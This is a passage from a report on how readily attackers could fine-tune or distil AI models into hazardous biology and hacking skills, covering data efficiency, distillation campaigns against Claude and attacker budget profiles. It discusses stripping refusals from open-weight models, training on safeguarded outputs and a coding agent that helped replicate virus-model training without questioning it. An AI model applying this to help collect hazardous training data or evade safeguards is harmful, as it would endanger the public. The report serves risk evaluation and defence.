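In their own results, training on 817 maths problems raised the model's score on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions mentioned earlier, from 48.0% to 66.7%. The maths problems can't have taught it much biology or chemistry, so they probably made it better at reasoning about science it already knew. An attacker might similarly use harmless, freely available maths data to improve a model's answers to some hazardous questions. But GPQA is multiple choice and doesn't test hazardous skills, and the model gained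 less than 4 points on a separate set of undergraduate science problems.

Nothing similar is likely to help a model that lacks the facts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models didn't recover the biology knowledge they were missing, even after long training on the subject. But the models were all small, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a much larger one would have relearned the material sooner.

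Filtering could also be less effective for larger models. Suppose a filter misses one document in a hundred, and one of the missed documents contains the only surviving description of a hazardous technique. A larger model might retain enough from that description for a few examples to bring it out later, even if a small model would retain nothing. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models that learn more from each example will need more thorough filtering. If they do, a developer couldn't assume that a filter that worked on a small model would work equally well on its larger successor.

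### From the frontier to open weights

Most attackers have to start from an open-weight model rather than one of the strongest closed models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by about 4 months. Casper and colleagues cite older estimates of 6 to 12 months.

The lag gives developers some warning. If a company finds that its new closed model needs only 50 examples to learn a hazardous skill, it should expect an open-weight model to need about as few soon, possibly within months. This forecast is rough because estimates of the lag are based on general capability. Two models with the same benchmark scores can have been pretrained on very different text, and the Qwen experiment shows how much that can matter when there are few examples.

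A four-month lag also leaves little time to prepare. An evaluator who takes three months to test a closed model and publish the results may have only a month left before attackers can download a comparable one.

### Has anyone measured this on hazardous skills?

The evidence that stronger models need fewer examples comes from harmless tasks: Python, translation, summarising, conversation and maths. None of the hazardous-skill experiments described earlier trained models of several sizes on the same data to see how many examples each one needed, so we can only infer that the trend holds for hazardous skills.

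It is fairly safe to infer that stronger models need few examples to bring out skills they already have from pretraining, because even small models have needed very little data for this. The inference is much weaker for facts that developers have filtered out of the training data, and for long tasks such as breaking into a network, where no one has shown that a few hundred well-chosen examples are enough.

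Evaluators could test whether stronger models need fewer examples without teaching a model anything dangerous. They could take a family of open-weight models that differ in size but had the same pretraining data, and train each one to find faults in ordinary laboratory protocols, using 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples. Comparing how many examples each model needed to reach a fixed threshold would show the effect of size. Repeating the test on a newer model of the same size would show how much better pretraining had reduced that number. Repeating it on the old models with newer training methods would show how many fewer examples they need now than when they were released.

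## Does someone who can supply the training data already have the skill?

Even if newer models need only a few hundred examples to learn a skill, somebody has to supply those examples. One objection to counting taught skills as a risk is that an attacker must already know how to do a hazardous task to write correct demonstrations of it, so a model that learns to copy the demonstrations adds nothing. For example, a biologist who can write 500 correct answers about failed experiments doesn't need a model to write another.

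### Why imitation seems to have a ceiling

A simple piece of mathematics supports the objection. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider a model that learns to imitate $k$ experts, each of whom answers an equal share of the questions. With unlimited data, the model learns the average of their answer distributions, so its expected score $R$ is the average of theirs:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

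Here $f_i$ is the $i$-th expert and $\hat f$ is the trained model. A perfect imitator can't outscore the best expert. If the attacker wrote all the data, there is only one expert ($k = 1$), and the model is exactly as good as the attacker.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss also gives the objection some practical support. Wallace and colleagues remark that assembling some of their datasets, namely biology datasets that OpenAI held internally, probably took more expertise than a novice has. A novice could have downloaded the public datasets but would have struggled to produce equivalents of the internal ones.

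A model that is only as good as its trainer can still be useful, because it can do the same work many times at once. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from advanced attackers who use AI to scale up their operations. A skilled hacker who trained a model to his own level could run a thousand copies of it. Extra copies matter much less if the attacker needs to succeed only once, as with growing a pathogen, so the objection that the trainer already has the skill is stronger in biology than in hacking.

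### Collecting data without understanding it

An attacker who lacks the skill may still be able to supply the training data, because other people have already written a lot of it. For example, someone who can't read Finnish could download a million Finnish web pages and train a model on them.

Some exercises are also easier to set than to solve. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a model to find the factors. Similarly, someone who deliberately puts an error into a laboratory protocol, as OpenAI did when training gpt-oss, knows where it is without having to find it.

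GovAI tested how far someone could get with data from an unfamiliar field. Over a weekend in March 2026, Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, tried to repeat Black and colleagues' work on Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers had filtered viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did most of the technical work. The table compares the median perplexity in the two studies (lower is better).

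| Study | Training viruses, before and after | Held-out viruses, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specialists, 2025 | 3.84 → 2.16 | 3.83 → 3.55 |
| Engineer with coding agent, 2026 | 3.61 → 2.44 | 3.60 → 3.09 |

Lukosiute's model improved by 0.57 bits per letter on the viruses it was trained on and by 0.22 bits on those held out of training. The held-out result was not statistically significant (p = 0.10): if training had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up about one time in ten. The two studies also used different sets of viruses, so the larger held-out gain doesn't show that the engineer did better than the specialists.

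The experiment cost about $760. GovAI describes this in one place as the total for computing and the agent, and in another as the cost of computing alone, with perhaps another $100 for the agent. The agent never refused or asked what the work was for.

GovAI gives several reasons to be cautious about the result. Lukosiute's task may have been easier than that of Black and colleagues, who didn't have the code another team had published for fine-tuning Evo 2. There was no comparison group working without an agent. Lukosiute was an experienced AI engineer, and someone with no background in either field might have got stuck. On the other hand, she stopped training while the model was still improving, so the results may understate what she could have achieved. GovAI considers the risk from the retrained model low, because other public models already do better on some of the tasks that matter for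 misuse.

The case study is good evidence that people can use biological data without understanding it, but DNA is close to the easiest kind of data to use this way. The model learns to predict the next letter, and the sequence contains the right answer, so nobody has to write a demonstration. Training a model to troubleshoot failed experiments requires explanations of what went wrong, and published papers mostly describe experiments that worked. GovAI also measured only perplexity, which poorly predicted more useful skills in earlier tests of Evo 2.

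Mistakes in the data are another problem for someone who doesn't understand it. In GovAI's experiment, one faulty record spoiled a training run of about eight hours before anyone noticed. Lukosiute could see that perplexity had stopped improving, but a novice training a model to give laboratory advice might have no such warning.

### One expert and many novices

One person can supply the data and another can misuse the model. Suppose an expert spends 500 hours writing examples, trains an open-weight model on them and publishes the result. The objection is right that the expert gains no skill from this. But if 1,000 novices download the model, the expert has spent only half an hour for each novice it helps.

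An expert who wanted to help strangers build a weapon could write a manual instead of training a model, so the model adds only what it can do beyond the manual. It could still help novices much more than a manual would, since it could suggest what to try next based on the details of a failed experiment. But an expert this malicious would be dangerous even without the model.

Experts with no bad intentions may be a bigger concern than malicious ones, because far more biologists have ordinary reasons to train a model than want to help terrorists. The biology start-up in METR's example would never publish instructions for a weapon, but it might publish a model it had retrained for drug research.

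Novices would still have to operate whatever the expert had built, and AI agents may also help with this. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND tested seven agents on choosing and running specialised biological software. The agents managed the initial interactions, which Lee and colleagues say could lower the expertise needed to use such tools. They recommend further tests of whether agents can use the tools to design anything.

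### Training on easy examples

An attacker who can't write hard examples may be able to write easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested how well easy examples work as a substitute. They compared a model's scores on hard questions after no training, after training on easy questions and after training on hard ones, using the measure

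$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Untrained}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Untrained}}.$$

If a model scores 40% untrained, 60% after training on hard examples and 56% after training on easy ones, the easy examples produce 16 of the 20 points gained from the hard ones, or 80%.

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions, ranging from primary-school science to university science and maths. They either put about ten examples in the prompt or trained the model, usually on 160 examples. Easy examples generally recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The benefit fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On university-level test questions, prompting with questions for 13-year-olds recovered 74% of the gap, and prompting with questions for 8-year-olds recovered 57%.

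Easy examples can be the better choice if hard ones cost more. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard example cost twice as much as an easy one, spending a fixed budget on easy examples rather than hard ones gave higher scores on hard questions more often than not. They hope this will let people train models in specialised fields such as biology and chemistry without much expert time, but acknowledge that it raises concerns about misuse.

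This seriously challenges the objection, but mainly where the skill is latent. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, and they say they aren't claiming to have taught it new skills. Easy biology questions couldn't supply facts that a developer had filtered out of the pretraining data. The measure also doesn't show how large the gap is. If hard examples would have added only 5 points, recovering 80% of the gap means a gain of 4.

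A later study found much weaker transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, based their difficulty ratings on how thousands of language models had answered each question, instead of on human judgement. They used a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly is

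$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

Researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most at neighbouring levels, and sometimes made the model worse at distant ones. The pattern was similar in all seven models, which had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because questions that people find hard are often not the ones that models find hard. Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between their difficulty ratings and most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. A set of questions that is easy for people may therefore contain many that are hard for models. The objection is about what a person can write, so human difficulty is what matters here, and Hase and colleagues' results are more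 relevant. Still, their largest gap was between primary school and university, which doesn't show that the same thing would happen between a biology textbook and an unsolved problem in virology.

The training method also seems to matter. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on procedures such as planning, training on cases with few steps and testing on cases with more. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the harder cases, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. Difficulty mattered even less in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), where training on grade-school maths questions and training on very hard ones led to final scores less than two points apart. But a teacher model supplied the training signal in that experiment, so it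 depended on already having a capable teacher.

### Checking answers instead of writing them

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's attempts but no demonstrations, and scoring an attempt can be much easier than solving the problem. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but is trivial to check. Similarly, in a hacking puzzle, a program can check whether the model has recovered the hidden text, so the trainer doesn't need to know how to break in.

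The formula for imitation doesn't apply here, because the model isn't copying anyone. It could in principle become better than its trainer, as chess programs have, but only if some of its attempts succeed. A popular method called GRPO makes a group of attempts at each problem and compares every attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average. In its simplest form, the training signal for attempt $i$ is

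$$A_i = r_i - \bar r.$$

If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero, so there is no training signal. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a critical failure mode. With 16 attempts per problem and a 10% chance of success on each, all of them fail about 19% of the time. If the chance is one in a thousand, they all fail about 98% of the time, and the trainer pays for a lot of computing that teaches the model nothing.

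Trainers can partly get around this by making the problems easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrote problems that were too hard for the model into simpler versions, which made as many as 18.9% of them solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. The model still could not solve at least four in five of the hard problems. A novice would also need a way to simplify a hazardous problem without knowing how to solve it.

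Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can teach a model beyond what it can already do. One common test gives the model $k$ attempts at each problem and counts a success if any is right. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes experiments by Yue and colleagues in which trained models often did better than the originals when $k$ was small but worse when it was large. This suggests that training made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, found that about two-thirds of the maths and coding studies it covered mainly reported better first attempts, while about a third reported solving problems that the models could not solve before.

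Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the models had already learned. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations of skills in models that already had the component skills. In a model that had memorised the combined task without learning the components, reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more likely. Park, Kaur and Arora found something similar in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), using a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Their models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training and to use new arrangements of the calculation, though some arrangements remained difficult.

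So an attacker can use reinforcement learning to teach a model a task the attacker can't do, but the model probably needs most of the component skills already. This also fits OpenAI's hacking experiment, where gpt-oss often failed at managing long tasks. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites similar results from maths, where reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they already knew, and weak planning limited their performance on new problems.

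### Combining what many people know

Imitation itself can also produce a model that is better than any of its sources, despite the formula given earlier, which assumes that the model reproduces the whole range of answers in its training data, including the mistakes. Users can lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely answers. Near zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, which works like a majority vote among its sources.

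Suppose 100 people answer a question. Twenty give the correct answer, and the other 80 are split evenly among 40 wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets only 2 votes, so the correct answer wins the vote even though most people were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues showed this with chess. They trained models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, without labelling the players by skill, and the models played at a rating of around 1500 at low temperature. Models trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than those players. The researchers attribute this to a lack of diversity in the data, since a vote corrects mistakes only if different players make different ones.

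For an attacker, it matters more whether a model can combine facts when no single author knew them all. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who each knew part of a large network of facts about fictional people and places. They trained a small Llama model on the experts' writing, then asked it questions that no single expert could answer, because each required one fact from one expert and a second from another.

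The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write out the intermediate fact before answering, it got over 60%. It could recall nearly all the individual facts, so its difficulty was in combining them.

This is evidence against the objection, but it isn't yet strong evidence about weapons. The model had to be trained on up to 80,000 examples of combined facts before it could combine new facts reasonably well, and each question needed only two facts. A laboratory project may depend on hundreds of decisions, many of which affect each other. Abreu and colleagues also say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. If all the sources share a misconception, combining them won't correct it.

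### Where the objection holds

The objection is strongest for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the laboratory bench and find hard to put into words. If an expert can't write it down, no one can put it into a text dataset. A video might capture some of it, but a model's description of a hand movement doesn't give the user the dexterity to perform it.

Some researchers doubt that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises a RAND paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, who argue that tacit knowledge can be broken down into separate abilities, many of which AI models could explain in words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian terrorist with no formal scientific training who learned enough from the internet to build a bomb. Brent and McKelvey say that his work was more complex than the laboratory techniques used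 with animal viruses.

One successful attacker is weak evidence about how many others would succeed, and Breivik worked with chemicals, not viruses. He also had to solve practical problems himself, which a model might have made easier. Trials that give novices a model and a real laboratory task can test this much more directly than Breivik's example or Brent and McKelvey's argument. If they are right, experts could put more of their practical skill into training data than people have assumed. A novice still couldn't write that data, so most of the added risk would come from experts who publish the models they train.

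Unpublished data is a simpler barrier. GovAI estimates that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost around $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 with 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it was trained on took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to produce, but an attacker can use it for free. If the results of a comparable hazardous programme had never been published, an attacker could not make up for the missing data with cheap computing.

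Withholding a dataset offers much less protection if it only compiles public material. Black and colleagues deliberately kept their collection of viral genomes private, but GovAI's engineer and her coding agent assembled a similar one from public sources. Unpublished measurements are better protected because someone would have to repeat the experiment to obtain them.

The objection also holds for tasks where only an expert can judge success. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that training with automatic checks works only when a program or tool can verify the output objectively, and that such checks usually capture a narrow idea of quality. A program can check whether a model has broken into a test server, but neither a program nor a novice can tell whether a new laboratory plan would work. An expert might have to read every plan, or someone might have to carry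 it out, which could take weeks for each attempt. The novice would also have trouble knowing when to stop training, because they might not be able to distinguish a model that has learned virology from one that has only learned to sound like a virologist.

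## Can another AI model supply the training data?

An attacker who can neither write training examples nor judge them might get another AI model to do it. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a "widely used and legitimate training method". Distillation matters for teachability because it can replace expert hours, the main obstacle in the earlier examples, with spending on computing.

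Take the group of three people with $50,000 who wanted to teach model B to troubleshoot protocols. If B needed worked examples, their biologist would have spent about 250 years writing 500,000 of them. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), citing Fortune, puts the price of text from Anthropic's Fable model at $50 per million tokens. At 1,000 tokens per example, the whole set would cost

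$$500{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times \frac{50}{1{,}000{,}000} = 25{,}000 \text{ dollars},$$

which is half of the group's money. Whether B is out of their reach now depends on whether a teacher would answer the questions, and how often it would be right.

### Worked answers

The simplest method is to collect questions, have the teacher answer them and fine-tune the student on the answers. To teach a small model school algebra, for example, someone could have a large model write out the solution to each problem. According to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, written-out reasoning is especially useful because the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer.

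The best-known examples are the small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Libon and colleagues cite these models as evidence that distilled models can do well at maths and coding for a fraction of the usual training cost. They used one of the distilled models, with 7 billion parameters, as the teacher for an even smaller student.

A stronger teacher isn't always enough, as OpenAI found when it tried to improve gpt-oss's hacking with a stronger model's solutions.

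### Checking the answers

Teachers make mistakes, so trainers often have the teacher attempt each question several times and keep only the answers that pass a check. For algebra, a program can compare the final answer with the one in the back of the textbook. Suppose the teacher is right with probability $p$, and the checker passes every right answer but also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those it passes is

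$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

The accuracy of the filtered training data depends on the teacher as well as the checker. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the checker lets through 10% of wrong answers, about 94% of the remaining examples are right. If the teacher is right only 5% of the time, the same checker leaves a set in which about 34% are right, so most are still wrong.

Filtering also skews the data towards easy questions, because it removes any question that the teacher never answers correctly. The student then has no examples of the problems where it most needs training.

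When no program can check an answer, another model can grade it. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade answers against written criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A grader can replace a human judge only to the extent that it is accurate on the subject. If it makes the same errors as the teacher, it will pass the wrong answers that most need removing.

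### Planting errors

A trainer who wants to teach a model to find faults can have another model, the teacher, create them. For example, the teacher can change one step of a correct bread recipe so that the loaf bakes at 80°C instead of 230°C. The trainer then has a faulty recipe and a record of the fault, without needing to know much about baking, and can get dozens of exercises from one correct recipe this way.

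Some of these exercises will be wrong. A change may be harmless, such as a little extra salt, or the original recipe may contain another mistake that nobody recorded. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, because a model tends to repeat the same kinds of change. A student could learn to recognise those changes and still be poor at explaining why somebody's bread didn't rise, so evaluators should test it on faults that happened by accident. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, and it still fell short of human experts, which suggests that this kind of data has limits even when skilled developers use it.

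### Turning a small library into a large one

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) say in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a model must see a fact stated in hundreds or thousands of different ways to learn it. This is a problem for anyone who has only a few documents on a subject. Earlier projects that adapted models to medicine or law used at least 14.9 billion tokens.

Yang and colleagues started with 265 articles and short books, which came to 1.3 million tokens, and had GPT-4 Turbo write much more text about them. Simply paraphrasing the documents soon stopped helping. It worked better to have the model list the people, places and ideas in each document, then write about how they were related, two or three at a time. For a linear algebra textbook, a new passage might explain what vectors have to do with linear spaces. A document with $n$ such items has

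$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}$$

pairs and groups of three. With 30 items that makes 4,495 possible passages, each of which presents the same facts from a different angle.

GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens this way, 350 times as many as in the original documents. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, on this text and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents without letting it see them. Training improved its score by 80% as much as access to the documents would have. Each doubling of the synthetic text raised the score by roughly the same amount, so each further gain required twice as much additional text as the last. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the same result from the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

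At the $50 price used above, 455 million tokens would cost about $23,000. Input would cost extra, and the amount could be considerable because the teacher has to reread the source document for every new passage.

Rewriting makes the size of a training set a poor guide to how much material an attacker had to find. Model B needed 500 million tokens, equivalent to 50,000 scientific articles of 10,000 tokens each. If rewriting produced 350 tokens for each original token, about 143 articles could yield the same number. But 143 articles contain far fewer facts than 50,000, and Yang and colleagues describe their method as rearranging knowledge, not adding to it. B would learn what was in those articles and might still fail the test. Evaluators who use synthetic data should report the size of the original material as well as the number of training tokens, because an attacker has to obtain the original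 material but can generate the training tokens from it.

Someone who already has the documents may not need to train anything. In this experiment, the untrained model with the documents did better than the trained model without them. The trained model with the documents did better than both.

### Query budget and data budget

Libon and colleagues distinguish two limits on people who copy a model (the teacher) through its interface. The *query budget* is the total number of requests they can send to the teacher. The *data budget* is the number of different prompts they have available. Earlier work usually treated these as one number and sent each prompt only once.

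Money, the provider's usage caps and its monitoring all limit the query budget. The data budget depends on how hard it is to come up with good prompts, which Libon and colleagues describe as costly to produce at scale. In their experiments, the data budget was 5,231 school maths problems.

Suppose a trainer has 1,000 maths problems and the teacher solves each with a 60% chance per attempt. With 1,000 requests, the trainer can expect about 600 correct solutions. With 4,000 requests, or four attempts per problem, the expected number is

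$$1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.4^4) \approx 974.$$

After that, more requests cover almost no new problems, and only adding problems will help. In practice this limit comes sooner, because the teacher can't solve some problems however many requests it gets.

Libon and colleagues don't count anything done on the attacker's own computers, including the training. This makes sense for a company that wants to know how well its interface resists copying, because the company controls only access to the teacher. But an estimate of teachability also has to include the attacker's computing and expertise. At one minute each, checking B's 500,000 examples would take the biologist in the earlier example more than four years of full-time work. In the six months available, the biologist could check about 12% of them. That would be plenty to estimate how many examples were wrong, but most of the wrong ones would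 stay in the data.

### How much copying have companies disclosed?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Google also disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

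Anthropic's later figures are much larger. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes an accusation against Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) then covered distillation and six other kinds of misuse. The table combines the February figures with those attributed to Anthropic by Lawfare, The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* and Exame.

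| Alleged operator | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---:|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12 million |

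The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice.

According to The Straits Times, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the responses. Customers write varied, realistic prompts for free, so a company with a popular chatbot needs to spend little on data. A small group has no such supply, but it might be able to buy one. The Free Press Journal reports an allegation that SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors.

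The companies also seem to want the strongest available teacher model. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, covers a narrower category of activity, attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the internal working that users normally don't see. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI said that the attempts did not necessarily succeed and that it wasn't sure a single actor was behind all of them.

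The companies making these accusations have commercial reasons to do so, and Anthropic also uses the accusations to argue for restricting chip exports to China. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. However, Exame reports that the FBI and two other American security agencies issued an alert on 8 September naming six Chinese companies that the agencies say have systematically mined American models since 2024.

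Even if every figure is right, a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much the students learned, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the core question. The accused companies also do a lot of their own training, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the final model's skill came from the teacher. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter from OpenAI to Congress describing a shift towards "multi-stage pipelines" that combine synthetic data with large-scale cleaning and further training on preferences.

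The campaigns are also only indirect evidence about hazardous skills. Anthropic's February list of what the three companies wanted includes reasoning, coding and using software tools, but not biology or chemistry. Coding and tool use overlap with hacking, though.

### Do the defences affect small attackers?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests the company's new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic measured this by the number of reasoning tokens extracted, and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. The estimate is Anthropic's own and can't include distillers the company hasn't noticed.

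A cut of that size would seriously hamper a company that wants 150 million exchanges, but it would matter much less to someone who needs 500 examples to bring out a skill the student model already has. Anthropic lists huge volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus as the signs of a distillation campaign, and 500 requests is a very small volume. Safeguards against dangerous content therefore matter more against such an attacker than safeguards against copying.

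### Refusals, mistakes and narrow gains

A well-safeguarded model refuses to write training examples on a hazardous subject. An attacker could instead use an open-weight model with its refusals removed, but would then be limited to the knowledge in that model. Safeguarded models can still produce some useful training data. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40% of the capability gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted leading model. Anthropic also considers illicitly distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs without permission, unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

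Students tend to inherit their teachers' mistakes. Taking a majority vote over many of the teacher's answers will remove occasional mistakes, but not those it makes consistently. Rewriting can reinforce a mistake. If a teacher misreads a date in a history book and then writes 200 passages that mention it, the student will learn the wrong date thoroughly. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the risk of invented facts by giving the teacher the source document each time it wrote.

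The gains can also be narrow. All 4,609 of Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions were about the 265 works they had trained on, so the result is no evidence that the model would know more about other works. Reasoning habits seem to generalize more than facts do, as LIMO's gains on science questions suggested. If the student model lacks the facts, an attacker would need a teacher model or documents that cover the particular hazardous subject.

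### Why train a student at all?

An attacker with a teacher model good enough to write the training data could ask that model for help instead. The student will usually be weaker, and training it costs money. If the teacher is an open-weight model, the attacker has little reason to train a student, except that a smaller model runs on cheaper hardware. A high score for the student would then be weak evidence of marginal risk, because the attacker already had a better model.

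There is more reason to train a student model when the teacher is closed. Suppose a travel company pays for a closed translation model for a month, saves 500,000 translations and trains a small model on them. If the provider cancels the account or raises its prices, the company can keep translating with its own model. It can also translate as much as it likes without anyone else seeing the text.

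The provider of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts and fix known weaknesses in its safeguards. None of this affects a student model that has already learned the skill from the closed model's outputs. If an attacker used a gap in the safeguards to collect training data, the effects could therefore be permanent, even if the gap lasted only a few weeks.

The attacker may not have to do the training, as in METR's example of the biology start-up. Anthropic warns that the risk multiplies if the makers of distilled models publish the weights. A small group could then download a distilled model without ever having access to the teacher model.

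## What budget should be assumed for each kind of attacker?

Three people with $50,000 could not have obtained the 500,000 worked examples that model B needed unless another AI model wrote them. A state programme could pay biologists to write them, for about $50 million at $100 an hour. The model and the test are the same in both cases, so evaluators can't say whether B is dangerous until they specify who would be training it.

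Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators should describe the attacker before they run a test. They already make assumptions about the attacker when they decide which tools a model can use or how many attempts it gets. Giving a model 100 attempts at a hacking puzzle assumes an attacker with more time and money than giving it five. If two companies make different assumptions and don't report them, their results will look comparable when they aren't.

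Describing the attacker matters especially for marginal risk, which depends on what the attacker can already do. A model that explains basic laboratory technique adds a lot to what a novice could do and almost nothing to what a virologist could do. Describing the attacker in advance also stops evaluators from picking a convenient one after seeing the scores. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial.

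### Six ways to describe an attacker

Zhang describes attackers by six attributes. Infrastructure has four tiers and the others have five.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in existing apps | Makes breakthroughs in AI methods | A standard vocabulary for reporting cyber threats |
| Domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has intuitive mastery of the field | Research on how people acquire skills |
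| Organisation | One to four people who share all the work | 100 or more, with institutional memory | 254 cases from a terrorism database |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | A model for analysing network intrusions |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Spending on past attacks |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Records of terrorist plots and network intrusions |

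The money tiers have the most concrete basis. Zhang looked for natural gaps in what attackers had spent, then checked the tiers against current prices. All amounts are in 2026 dollars.

| Money | Past example | What it could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British MP in 2010 (at most $75) | Consumer access to a leading AI model |
| $1,000–$50,000 | Attempted train bombings in Germany in 2006 | Heavy use of a paid AI model |
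| $50,000–$1 million | Attacks of 11 September 2001 (about $900,000) | A small cluster of AI chips |
| $1 million–$10 million | Campaigns by Conti, a ransomware gang | Large-scale malicious fine-tuning |
| Over $10 million | Sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo (about $69 million) | Pretraining a leading model |

Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. That amount is therefore a reasonable guess for a typical terrorist cell's budget. But the attackers may have been able to raise much more than they spent. Aum Shinrikyo, which set out to make a nerve agent, spent over 70 times as much as the 11 September attackers. A budget based on typical terrorists could therefore be far too low for a group that wanted a biological weapon.

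The time tiers have a weaker basis. For terrorism, Zhang uses the length of planning in 272 American cases. In about a fifth of them, planning took ten days or less. For hacking, Zhang uses the time intruders spent inside a network before anyone noticed them, a median of 14 days in 2025. This second figure leaves out preparation, which is when an attacker would train a model. Zhang acknowledges that the two figures measure different things and treats both as rough proxies.

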